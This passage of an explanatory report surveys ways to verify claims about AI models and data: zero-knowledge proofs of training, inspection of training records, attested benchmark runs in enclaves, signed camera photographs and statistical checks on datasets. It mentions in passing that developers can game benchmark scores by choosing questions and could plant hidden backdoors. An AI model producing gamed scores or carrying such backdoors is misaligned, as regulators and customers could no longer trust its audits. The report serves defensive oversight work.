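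This procedure is good at finding widespread mistakes but could miss a small, targeted fraud. Suppose the bank with 100,000 applicants keeps them all in the register but records 2,000 of its 10,000 nonwhite denials as applications that the customer withdrew. A calculation like the one in the experiment, which uses only approvals and denials, would then give a denial rate of 8,000 out of 48,000, or 16.7%, and a gap of 6.7 points instead of 10. Only 2% of the register is false. The chance that 35 random files include at most one of the false entries is

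0.98³⁵ + 35 × 0.02 × 0.98³⁴ ≈ 85%.

An examiner who finds even one such file may become suspicious, and the guidelines allow them to order corrections below the threshold if the errors would make an analysis unreliable. But there is about a 49% chance that the first 35 files contain none.

Examiners can also order a bank to add missing applications to its register. But a random sample drawn from the register can't reveal which applications are missing, just as an auditor who starts from an exchange's customer list can't find customers left off it. To find missing applicants, examiners would need outside records, such as credit bureaus' logs of the reports the bank ordered.

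### What happens when they are wrong

According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), many Bank of America loan officers didn't ask applicants the legally required questions about race, ethnicity and sex, and recorded that the applicants had chosen not to answer. The bank reported these false responses to the government every year. It had monitored how often each officer recorded missing answers, but stopped in 2016. The companywide rate of missing answers rose from 6% to 17% by the beginning of 2020.

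In 2020 a single customer complaint led the bank to review its data. It found 113 loan officers who had recorded a refusal on every application they took over three months, and later identified roughly 290 more who had done so in some other three-month period. The bank reported the problem to the government and resumed its monitoring. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Since it received over 300,000 mortgage applications a year, the penalty comes to about $5 per application over the period the order covers. That is unlikely to matter much to a bank with $2.5 trillion in assets. The order also required training, call recording and regular audits, which probably cost more.

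A fairness proof based on these filings could have passed every cryptographic check, but it would have covered only applicants whose race the bank had recorded, because the others count in neither group. The order doesn't say whether the missing answers made the bank's lending look fairer or less fair. The rate of missing answers was a warning sign that an examiner could have found by comparing the bank with other lenders. The bank made this comparison in 2013, when its branch-based loan officers recorded no answer for about 13% of applicants, compared with about 10% at other large banks.

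### Applicants who never appear

Some applicants are missing from the registers even if every lender follows the rules. A lender doesn't have to report ordinary mortgages if it made fewer than 25 in either of the two previous years, according to the eCFR's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)*. Lenders without an office in a metropolitan area are exempt, and so are banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less, the CFPB's threshold for collecting data in 2026. The rules also exclude loans for farming, temporary financing and loans secured by empty land.

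Banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year can leave many details out of the register, including the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios. Those ratios are two of the four inputs to the experiment's model, so the register alone would not be enough to repeat the test at a lender that omits them.

The register includes people who ask for preapproval if the lender denies them, if they turn down an approval or if they go on to get a home-purchase loan. It omits people who withdraw the request while the lender is still considering it. In general, an application is a request that follows the lender's own procedures. If a loan officer persuades nonwhite callers that applying would be a waste of time, many of them will never apply, so they won't appear in the register. The register could still be accurate and complete under the rules, and the bank's approval rates could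 still be equal across racial groups.

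## Proving which data a model was trained on

The lending proofs took the bank's model as given. An examiner might also want to know what data the bank trained it on, for example whether the data included records the bank had no right to use. A zero-knowledge proof of training provides part of the answer. It shows that running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset produces the model's weights, without revealing the weights or the data.

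Melissaris and colleagues require the developer to prove, in the notation of the first section, that

there exist D, W, s and t such that Com(D; s) = c, Com(W; t) = k and W = Train(D).

In a proof of a benchmark score, the weights are an input that the developer may have obtained in any way, whereas in a proof of training they are the output of a public algorithm, so the dataset determines them.

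When a developer denies having trained on a novelist's book, a search of the committed data can't settle the dispute, because the developer may have left the book out of the commitment. If the developer must also prove that training on the committed data produced the model, it can't simply omit the book, because training on the remaining data would almost certainly give different weights.

### How ZKAudit works

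ZKAudit, a system from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues' *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), produces such proofs for small neural networks. One of its test models sorts photographs of skin into 23 diseases and learned from 15,557 labelled images. For a model like this, the procedure is:

1. The developer commits to each labelled photograph, sorts the commitments and publishes the list.
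2. A public source of random values fixes the order in which training uses the photographs. A developer who could choose the order might use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
3. Training goes through the photographs in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. For every batch, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and that batch.
4. The developer publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

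Each proof starts from the weights the previous one ended with, so together they cover the training from a known starting point to the finished model. The verifier learns the model's architecture but not its weights.

Later, an outsider can propose an audit function F, which is a program that takes the data and the weights as input. The developer runs F and publishes the output, with a proof that it used the same data and weights as in the training proof. It can refuse a function that would give too much away, such as one that prints the whole dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced several audits:

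| Audit | What F computes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | How highly a recommender system ranks one film compared with a sample of others | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Copyright | Whether each training image differs enough from a rightsholder's image | $108 |
| Demographics | Summary statistics on the groups that appear in the training data | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the developer retrains with different inputs | $8,456 |

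The two prices for the censorship audit are for 600 samples, which estimate the film's rank to within 5 percentage points, and 14,979 samples, which estimate it to within 1 point. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from n random samples is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), which is about 10% in both cases. As with the lending records, this bound holds only if the developer can't choose the samples.

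The copyright audit covered 1,020 photographs of flowers, at about 10 cents each. The researchers fine-tuned an existing image model, or trained it further, on these photographs, but the audit doesn't cover the images the model had already learned from. A proof about one training run also doesn't cover other runs, so a developer could train on text that another model wrote after learning from the novelist's book.

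### Model sizes and costs

ZKAudit's image models are versions of MobileNet v2, which has roughly 3.5 million parameters in its standard size. At that size, proving a training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The cheapest training proof for an image model within one point of its usual accuracy cost $282. With the most precise arithmetic, the skin classifier scored 38.5%, compared with 39.0% after ordinary training.

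ZKBoost, a system by Melissaris and colleagues, proves that XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees and are popular with banks, were trained correctly. It saves work by checking the finished trees instead of repeating the search that built them. For each tree, the proof establishes which leaf every record ends up in, adds up statistics from the leaves to the root, and confirms that no other split would have scored better. This took 19 to 53 minutes on a fast local network for 100 trees with up to 32 leaves each. Even for the smallest dataset, with 569 breast-cancer records, the prover and verifier had to exchange 52 gigabytes. The proof is also interactive, so it convinces only the verifier who takes part.

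Kaizen, a system from 2024, can prove training steps for a neural network with 10 million parameters. It takes about 15 minutes to prove each step on a batch of 16 images, according to Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*. At that speed, proving one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the test, would take 3,125 steps and nearly 33 days. The proof stays at 1.63 megabytes regardless of the number of steps. Garg and colleagues' proof covers more records, 262,144, but only for logistic regression, which has about one weight per input.

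These models are far smaller than the ones for which developers can prove individual answers, the largest of which has about 400 billion parameters. A proof of training has to cover every step of a long computation, rather than the single run of the finished model that produces a multiple-choice answer.

### Inspecting a training record instead

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, judged cryptographic proofs too slow for large models and looked for evidence that takes less computation. In their approach, the developer gives the verifier a record of the training run, containing the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier repeats only a few segments between checkpoints, compares the results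 with the record, and uses quicker tests on the rest.

One safeguard is a random seed that the developer can't choose freely. If the dataset consists of the items d₁ to dₙ, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), u),

where H is a hash function and u is a number that the developer picks, so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If a dishonest developer later swaps in a more respectable dataset, the new hashes give a different seed and a different order, which the saved checkpoints won't match.

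The other new test relies on the fact that models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. A model's loss on a passage measures how badly it predicts the text. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the model's loss on a certain passage is 3.0, so its memorisation of the passage is 0.2. If the developer says it trained the model on this passage between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, memorisation should jump at the seventh and fade afterwards. A verifier can look for this pattern in a small random sample of the data.

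Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training. They exposed records that combined different runs or contained invented checkpoints. They also flagged segments in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it listed.

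Undisclosed extra data is harder to find, because the verifier can't measure the memorisation of a passage it doesn't know about and has to rely on the weights instead. When the researchers added 5% of computer code to one segment of ordinary text, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and repeating the segment without the code gave a different result. But a segment held about 490 million tokens, so the added code came to about 25 million, roughly the length of 190 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, since small additions are enough for either. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training language models, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance.

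The verifier in this scheme sees everything, so the developer has to trust it with trade secrets. But unlike the verifier of a zero-knowledge proof, it can read the data and may notice that the data looks wrong. Choi and colleagues suggest that future versions could run the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Who vouches for the records

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call ZKAudit "trustless" and say that it works without third parties. This is nearly true of the computation. The version they tested relies on public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together, and it is secure if at least one of them was honest. A variant with larger proofs doesn't require trusting any of them.

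But the developer supplies the list of commitments, and the guarantee starts from that list. Suppose a hospital wants to buy the skin classifier and asks whether the 15,557 photographs were licensed, unaltered and correctly labelled, and whether any were left out. Only the photographers or their patients can say whether they gave permission. To find out whether someone retouched an image, the hospital needs the clinic's original. The labels depend on the doctors' diagnoses, some of which may be wrong even if everyone was honest. To learn whether the developer dropped the difficult cases, it would have to compare the photographs with the clinics' patient lists.

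In an appendix on auditing Twitter's recommendations, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that the auditor must separately be convinced that the input data are valid. They suggest using vSQL, a system for proving that a database query returned the right answer. This would show that the training data came out of the company's database unchanged, but not how the data got there. Because the company also runs the database, the verifier would still need evidence from someone else about the data's origin.

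### ZKPROV: a signature from the data's owner

Namazi and colleagues take their anchor from an authority that owns the data, such as a hospital. Their system, ZKPROV, works as follows:

1. The hospital builds a hash tree over its dataset and signs the root, together with a description of the contents. It must be honest about what the records are, and ZKPROV assumes that it is.
2. A model provider checks the signature and fine-tunes a base model on the dataset. It commits to the signed description and to Δ, the change in the weights of each layer.
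3. The provider derives a random-looking vector v for each layer from secret values in its commitments. It then computes B = Δ · v, which serves as a fingerprint of the change.
4. With each answer to a user, the provider proves that the signature is valid, that it computed B correctly, and that Δ is the difference between the new weights and the old ones. It also ties the proof to the user's question and the answer, so that nobody can reuse it for another one.

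ZKPROV doesn't prove the individual training steps, so it is fast enough for a much larger model. Namazi and colleagues tested it with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. One of their tables gives about 1.5 seconds per proof for 32 layers, but another gives 122 seconds.

They argue that the model couldn't have reached its final state without exposure to the signed data. The four steps don't seem to establish this. Suppose a layer has two weights, and fine-tuning on the hospital's records changes them from (1, 2) to (4, 1). Then Δ = (3, −1), and if v = (2, 5), B = 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1. Another provider gets the same signed dataset but fine-tunes the same layer on scraped web pages and ends up with (2, 2). That provider has Δ = (1, 0) and B = 2, and can prove these values just as easily. Every check compares the new weights with the old ones, and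 none depends on how the provider produced the new ones.

The formal definition of soundness has the same gap. It counts a proof as a forgery only if the authority never signed the dataset's description, so a provider who obtains a signed dataset and ignores it doesn't violate the definition. The guarantee therefore depends on the provider being honest in step 2. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen. That would solve the problem if the proof of training covered the dataset under the signed root, but the developer would again have to prove every training step.

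### The Delft protocol: comparing two secret datasets

Sharma's system, from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes a proof of training from the start. It is meant for a dispute in which a bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a model on stolen customer records, but handing those records to an auditor could break privacy law. The protocol lets the auditor find out which of the company's training records also belong to the bank, without seeing any of the records.

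1. The bank computes a key from each of its customer records and publishes a commitment to the set of keys before training begins. It must include only its own records, because nobody checks where it got them.
2. The company publishes commitments to its training data in two forms. There is one for each column, such as age or credit limit, and one for each row, which describes a single customer. It must use the same data for both.
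3. The company trains its model and proves, using the column commitments, that it carried out each step correctly.
4. The bank derives a key from each of the company's row commitments and proves either that the key is in its own set or that it isn't. It can't give a false answer, but it could refuse to take part.
5. The auditor checks the proofs from both sides.

Another reason the bank must commit first is that the company's row commitments are public and the keys come from them. A bank that committed later could copy those keys into its own set and accuse an innocent company.

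The most serious weakness is in step 2, where no proof forces the columns and the rows to contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on stolen records through the columns, present clean ones in the rows, and pass both checks. Sharma states as an assumption that the two match, and outlines a further proof that would remove the need for it. Until someone builds that proof, the protocol relies on the company to honestly use the same data in both.

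Sharma tested the matching with a training set of 4,096 records, of which between 5% and 100% came from the bank. The auditor classified every record correctly, but the tests didn't include a company that cheated. Proving one training step on 256 records with 23 fields each took about 3 seconds. Sharma estimates that 100 steps on a dataset of 30,000 customers would take about 10 hours, which seems acceptable for a single investigation.

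A match doesn't prove theft, because the bank may have licensed the record to the company. The auditor would need to read the contract to find out. If nothing matches, the company could still have taken its data from a different bank.

### Near-copies and filters

The protocol looks for exact matches, and each key depends on all the values in a record. If a company added a year to some customers' ages and took a year off everyone else's, the protocol would find almost no overlap. The bank's proof would correctly show that hardly any of the rows were in its set, although the model would have learned almost the same things from the altered rows as from the originals.

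Even unaltered records could fail to match, because Sharma's software first rescales each column so that its smallest value becomes −1 and its largest becomes 1. If ages in the bank's data run from 20 to 70, a 40-year-old gets the value −0.2. If they run from 20 to 80 in the company's data, the same person gets −0.33 and a different key. The two sides would have to agree on the scaling beforehand. False matches are also possible because two customers with identical values in every field share a key. This should be rare with 23 financial fields but would be common with five yes-or-no questions.

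A similarity test would catch more of the altered records. ZKAudit's copyright audit uses one, comparing features of the images instead of their exact bytes. Someone then has to choose how similar two images must be to count as a match. If the threshold is too low, the audit flags unrelated images, and if it is too high, the audit misses cropped or recoloured copies. The proof shows only that the developer applied the chosen threshold correctly.

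Safety filters have the same limitation. A developer could prove that it ran a classifier on every document in its training set and that each one scored below the limit for harmful content. Suppose a million of a billion documents were harmful and the filter removed 99% of them. The remaining 10,000 harmful documents would all score below the limit, so the proof would be valid. A regulator could still use the proof to confirm that the developer applied the filter it had promised to use.

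A better classifier would leave fewer such documents, but even data that pass safety screening can make a model misaligned. Proving that a developer applied a filter therefore doesn't prove that the remaining data are harmless.

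## Hardware that signs what it ran or recorded

Cryptographic proofs of training are slow because they turn every step of the computation into equations. A verifier who trusts the chip maker can get similar assurance with less computing by having the chip sign a record of what it ran. Some cameras and other devices also sign what they record, and those signatures can be evidence of where data came from.

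### How a chip attests to its code

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a program on someone else's server, and wants to be sure that the server is running that program and not an altered copy. With a typical trusted execution environment, the procedure goes like this:

1. The hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement. If m is the measurement so far and c is the next piece of code, the new measurement is H(m, H(c)). Changing a single byte anywhere gives a different final value, and software that loads later can't reverse an earlier step.
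2. The program creates a key pair and keeps the secret key in protected memory. It passes the hardware the public key, a nonce from the hospital and hashes of any data it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and these values with its own secret key, which no software can extract. The maker has certified the matching public key.
4. The hospital checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts the records so that only this program can read them.

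The nonce prevents the server's owner from passing off an old attestation as a new one. If the source code is public, the hospital can get the expected value in step 4 by building the program itself and calculating the measurement. Otherwise it needs the value from someone who has inspected the code. A program with a bug or a back door also has a measurement, so a match identifies the program but doesn't show that it works properly.

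In an attestation of computation, hardware signs a statement that a certain program turned input D into result r. This is nearly the same claim as in a zero-knowledge proof, except that the verifier trusts a manufacturer instead of mathematics. The attestation leaves the same gap, because D can be any file. In an attestation of origin, a device signs a statement that it recorded D itself, and this can serve as an anchor. Town Crier, the oracle that reads websites from inside an enclave, attests to a computation whose input is a website's reply.

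### A benchmark inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply attestation to safety tests for AI models. They consider a developer who won't share its weights and an auditor who won't show the developer its questions. The main protocol has five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the code that asks them and marks the answers.
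2. An enclave starts up and publishes an attestation that includes a fresh public key.
3. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts its weights with that key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with anything else, and outputs a single score.
5. The hardware signs hashes of the model and the test together with the score. The enclave publishes the result in a public log and shuts down.

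In the paper's pseudocode, the signed values include the two hashes but not the score. This is probably a slip, since the text says the attestation covers the score. Implementations should follow the text, because otherwise the server's owner might be able to publish a different score next to a genuine signature.

The first section described a developer whose model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If that developer uploads the model and 500 questions it selected, the hardware will sign a score of 90%. If the auditor uploads all 1,000 questions instead, the hardware will sign a score of 70%. Both attestations are valid, and the enclave runs the same code both times. The 70% score is more informative only because the developer didn't choose the questions.

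The hardware keeps the auditor's questions secret and unchanged, which makes it easier for the auditor to supply them. A zero-knowledge proof of a score usually doesn't keep the questions secret from the developer, who needs them to compute the proof and could then train its next model on them. An enclave hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor.

Readers of the public log need a way to tell the two scores apart. The log contains a hash of the test, but a hash doesn't show who uploaded the file. The auditor or the regulator therefore has to publish the hash of the approved test, so readers can reject a result with any other hash. Readers still have to trust the auditor's judgement about which questions to ask.

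The protocol should also make it harder to report only the best of 20 runs. Each enclave creates its own key, so the auditor has to encrypt the test again for every new enclave and can count the developer's attempts. This doesn't work if the auditor helps the developer hide the failures.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in it. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), summarising documents and responding to toxic messages.

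| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. A test of 1,000 questions with answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the graphics processor.

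The enclave doesn't seem to affect the answers. With 500 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points, so the difference between 51.4% and 52.6% could easily be due to chance. The difference from the graphics processor is larger mostly because the enclave had too little memory for the full model. The researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each and also shortened its input limit.

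Their design lets a developer compress a model inside an enclave, which attests that the small version came from the large one. The developer can then submit the small version for testing and sell the large one. As with Solberg's whole-number models, customers get a slightly different model from the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. The verifier would then depend on two manufacturers, because the CPU and GPU each have a protected environment and produce their own attestation. Intel and Nvidia offer a combined service that checks both attestations.

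For the prototype, zero-knowledge proofs are no longer orders of magnitude slower than enclaves, as the paper says they are. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proving 100,000 tokens would cost about $1.56, and that price is for a model four times as large. But Solberg's proofs don't hide the weights, and the developer would have to see the questions.

### A receipt for every answer

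After the test, the developer can also serve customers from an enclave. The enclave first checks that the model's hash matches the one in the public log. For each prompt, the hardware then signs a statement that links the model, its test score, the prompt and the answer.

This would remove two difficulties with South and colleagues' system of challenges. The signed statement is evidence that the provider gave the disputed answer, and the customer can take it to a regulator. The customer also doesn't have to challenge answers at random to try to catch a provider who sometimes uses a cheaper model. If every answer should come with an attestation, the first answer from the cheaper model will lack a valid one, and the customer's software can reject it immediately.

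### Who has the machine

Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers can intercept and forge network traffic, control the server's other software and get physical access to the machine. They rely on the enclave's isolation and encrypted memory to keep them out. They don't try to prevent attackers from shutting the service down.

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on such hardware that could expose data from its encrypted memory. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the latest of these attacks doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD plans no fixes for the same reason, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The threat model in *Attestable Audits* therefore requires more protection than Intel and AMD promise, although the paper lists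 both companies' hardware as alternatives to Amazon's.

It matters who has physical access to the machine. A developer that runs a safety test on its own servers has a reason to want a better score and has access to the chip that signs it. The machine would be safer in a data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor controls. In the prototype, Amazon both supplies the protected hardware and keeps it in its own buildings, so the verifier has to trust Amazon in both roles.

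Rezabek (2025) points out in *Proof of Cloud* that an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. A dishonest operator might combine valid attestations from different machines to make it look as if a program ran somewhere safe. Rezabek's design ties the attestation to evidence from a security chip in the same machine, so a verifier can check that the program ran in a trusted data centre. The verifier then depends on that data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware.

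Another precaution is to run the same test on several manufacturers' hardware. Suppose there are three platforms, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker could forge the same score on all three only if all three were broken, which has a probability of about 0.01% (0.05³). But one broken platform is enough to leak the questions or the weights, and the chance that at least one is broken is 14% (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5% for a single platform. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between the reliability of the score and the secrecy of the questions and weights.

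### Cameras that sign photographs

A camera can sign data it captured itself, whereas an enclave can't establish where its input came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed records of an image's origin and edits. A camera that follows it hashes each photograph, adds details such as the time and camera model, and signs the result. Changing the file afterwards invalidates the signature. Editing software that follows the standard can record the changes and add its own signature, but the verifier then has to trust that software too.

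C2PA describes a shortcut that avoids including a measurement of the camera's code with the signature. The camera lets only approved software use the signing key, so the signature itself implies that approved software handled the image.

The verifier also needs to know whose key made the signature. For Nikon's Z6 III, an outside company issues a certificate for the key, and the photographer imports the certificate into the camera through Nikon's cloud service, according to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*. Photographers should delete the certificate before selling the camera, presumably because the new owner could otherwise keep signing with it. C2PA (2025) maintains a list of trusted issuers, open to any organisation that meets its requirements, and certifies products at two security levels. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity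 Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a C2PA system in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system adds trusted timestamps, which are useful because a photographer can usually set a camera's clock to any date.

### Nikon's valid signature on an invented photograph

Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6 III on August 27, 2025, in firmware version 2.00. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it within about a week. The camera's multiple-exposure mode blends several pictures into one, and the photographer can choose an existing file on the memory card as the first picture. Horshack chose a file from a second camera, which had no certificate, and the first camera blended it into a new photograph and signed the result.

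The file from the second camera was still a photograph, though of a screenshot. Horshack then wrote software to convert any digital image into Nikon's raw file format, and got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* shows that an online checking tool accepted the picture.

The camera's firmware signed a picture whose contents hadn't all come from the sensor. Nobody stole a key or broke any cryptography, and the firmware was Nikon's own, so an attestation of the camera's code would have been correct. As with Bonzo's faulty signature check, better engineering can fix this. For example, the firmware could refuse to sign any picture that includes a file from the card.

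Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. About two weeks later, it told users it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their images could no longer prove where the images came from. This included honest photographers' images, because a verifier couldn't reliably distinguish their signatures from those on fake images.

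Even then, a camera that didn't reconnect to Nikon's cloud service could keep signing, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The available checking tools could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, the tools rejected his images. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic. Nikon couldn't fix this itself, because other people maintain the tools.

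The service was still disabled on August 25, 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The published changes in the camera's October update include no repair, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026). Nikon appears not to have announced a restart as of early December.

### A photograph of a screen

A camera without any such fault can still sign a misleading picture. Someone could display an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor, photograph the monitor and get a valid signature. The signed record would be true, since the camera did take that photograph at that time. But a sensor only measures the light that reaches it. If the monitor and a real flood produced the same light at the sensor, the two files would be the same, and by the two-worlds argument the verifier could not tell from any signature on them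 which scene the camera had photographed.

In practice, the light from a real scene differs from the light from a screen, and a camera can measure more of it. Sony's cameras can record extra information to check that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. On December 2, 2026, Sony extended its verification service to individual photographers (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). A licence to sign images costs $24.99 a year, and the service can issue a report that the photographer shares as a link.

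This should stop the easiest form of the trick. It would not catch an actor lying in fake blood, or a real flood that the photographer attributes to the wrong city, because both scenes are three-dimensional. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) states that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether it shows what someone claims.

The verifier of a signed photograph therefore has to trust somewhat different things from the verifier of a signed test score:

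| | Enclave that runs a test | Camera that signs photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The chip isolates the program and measures it correctly. | The firmware signs only what the sensor has just recorded. |
| Keys | The maker protects its signing keys and withdraws those of broken chips. | Issuers give certificates only to real cameras, and checking tools reject revoked ones. |
| Custody | Nobody with a reason to cheat can tamper with the machine. | The photographer hasn't extracted the key or replaced the sensor's signal. |
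| Scene | There is no scene, so the verifier relies on whoever supplied the file. | Nobody staged the scene or described it falsely. |

Custody is a harder problem for cameras. A safety test can run in a neutral data centre, but photographers have to carry their own cameras, and a dishonest photographer can spend months taking one apart.

### Which AI data a device could sign

If the hardware and keys are sound, an attestation can show which device produced a file, which code it was running, and that nobody has changed the file since. A nonce can also show that the device signed after a certain moment, and a trusted timestamp can show that it signed before another. Attestation is most useful for data that a device creates, because the device can sign the data at the moment of capture.

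Medical images are a good candidate for signing by the camera. The buyer of the skin classifier in the previous section couldn't tell whether someone had retouched the training photographs. If the clinics' cameras had signed each photograph, the developer could have shown that it started from unaltered originals. Cropped or resized files would no longer match the signatures, so the developer would also need to prove that it had made no other changes. The signatures wouldn't show that the patients had given permission or that the diagnoses were right.

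A camera could also help show that the set is complete by numbering its photographs and signing the numbers. A buyer who receives photographs numbered 1 to 200 with 17 missing knows that someone left them out. But a clinic that wanted to hide its difficult cases could photograph them with a second camera.

The server that runs a model can also sign each prompt and answer as it handles them, which produces a signed log of the model's behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose operator might need to prove in court after an accident that the model controlling the car at the time had passed its audit. For a chatbot, signed logs would show that the company hadn't rewritten its customers' messages, but not whether an employee had typed some of them while posing as a customer.

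Most text has no such capture point. Most of the books and web pages in a training set weren't signed when they were written, and a signature added today can't show who wrote them. A laptop could sign every keystroke of a contractor who writes test questions or labels photographs, but the contractor could still retype a chatbot's answer, just as a camera can photograph a screen.

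## A data buyer checking a dataset with independent samples

A buyer of text can rarely rely on a device's signature, but may be able to collect some records independently and compare them with the seller's claims. This takes a few hundred records for some claims and millions for others.

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) considers a seller that wants to convince a buyer that its dataset has certain statistical properties, while revealing as little of the data as possible. The seller knows everything about the dataset and may lie. The buyer can draw a small number of records at random, without the seller's interference, and exchange messages with the seller.

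### The model

Each record has one of k possible outcomes. For example, if a record consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, k is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The dataset is a probability distribution over these outcomes. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any group of outcomes. If 80% of the people in one dataset and 50% in another live in cities, the distance is at least 0.3.

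A protocol tells the buyer what to send, what to expect back and when to accept. It has to meet two conditions:

- If the claim is true, an honest seller can get the buyer to accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false by more than an agreed distance, the buyer accepts with a probability of at most 1/3, whatever the seller does.

The buyer can reduce the one-in-three chance of error by repeating the protocol with fresh records. If it runs the protocol 25 times and accepts the majority result, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 4%. The conditions give no guarantee for claims that are only slightly false.

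### Why a seller can't help to prove uniformity

A distribution is uniform if all k outcomes are equally common. Canonne and colleagues doubt that anyone would pay for uniform data, since buyers could generate it themselves. But a buyer might want a balanced dataset, such as speech recordings spread evenly over thousands of combinations of accent, age and topic.

Without the seller's help, a buyer needs on the order of √k records to test whether a dataset is uniform over k possible outcomes. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, but the dataset contains only half of them, all equally often. A buyer who draws 10 records will almost certainly see 10 different outcomes, just as it would with a uniform dataset. Since it doesn't know which half is missing, it can only check how often outcomes repeat. With 5,000 records, it should expect about 12.5 matching pairs if the dataset is uniform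 and about 25 if half the outcomes are missing, which is usually enough to tell the two apart.

Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, showed that a message from an all-powerful seller doesn't reduce this number. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, extended the result to conversations of any length. The argument is short. Suppose some protocol could verify uniformity over a million outcomes with only 50 records. The buyer knows what a uniform distribution looks like, so it can work out what an honest seller of uniform data would say, and play both parts:

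1. It draws 50 records from the real dataset.
2. Whenever the protocol calls for a message from the seller, the buyer writes the message that an honest seller of uniform data would send.
3. It accepts or rejects as the protocol prescribes.

If the data are uniform, these messages are what an honest seller would send, so the buyer accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the data are far from uniform, these messages are what a lying seller could send, and the protocol ensures that the buyer accepts any lying seller with probability at most 1/3. The buyer could therefore test for uniformity with 50 records and no seller. No such test exists, so the protocol can't exist either.

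The same reasoning seems to apply to cryptographic proofs. The buyer could invent a uniform dataset, commit to it and prove in zero knowledge that it is uniform, so such a proof from the seller can't reduce the number of records the buyer needs from the real source. The argument fails if the seller sends something the buyer couldn't have made, such as a hospital's signature on the data.

### What a seller's help does save

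A seller can help more with questions that have many possible answers, such as how many different outcomes occur in the data, how unpredictable the data are (their entropy) or how far they are from uniform. A buyer working alone needs on the order of k / log k records to estimate any of these. With Herman and Rothblum's protocol, the buyer can verify a seller's answer using roughly √k records. The table ignores constant factors and some logarithms, so it shows only how fast the numbers grow.

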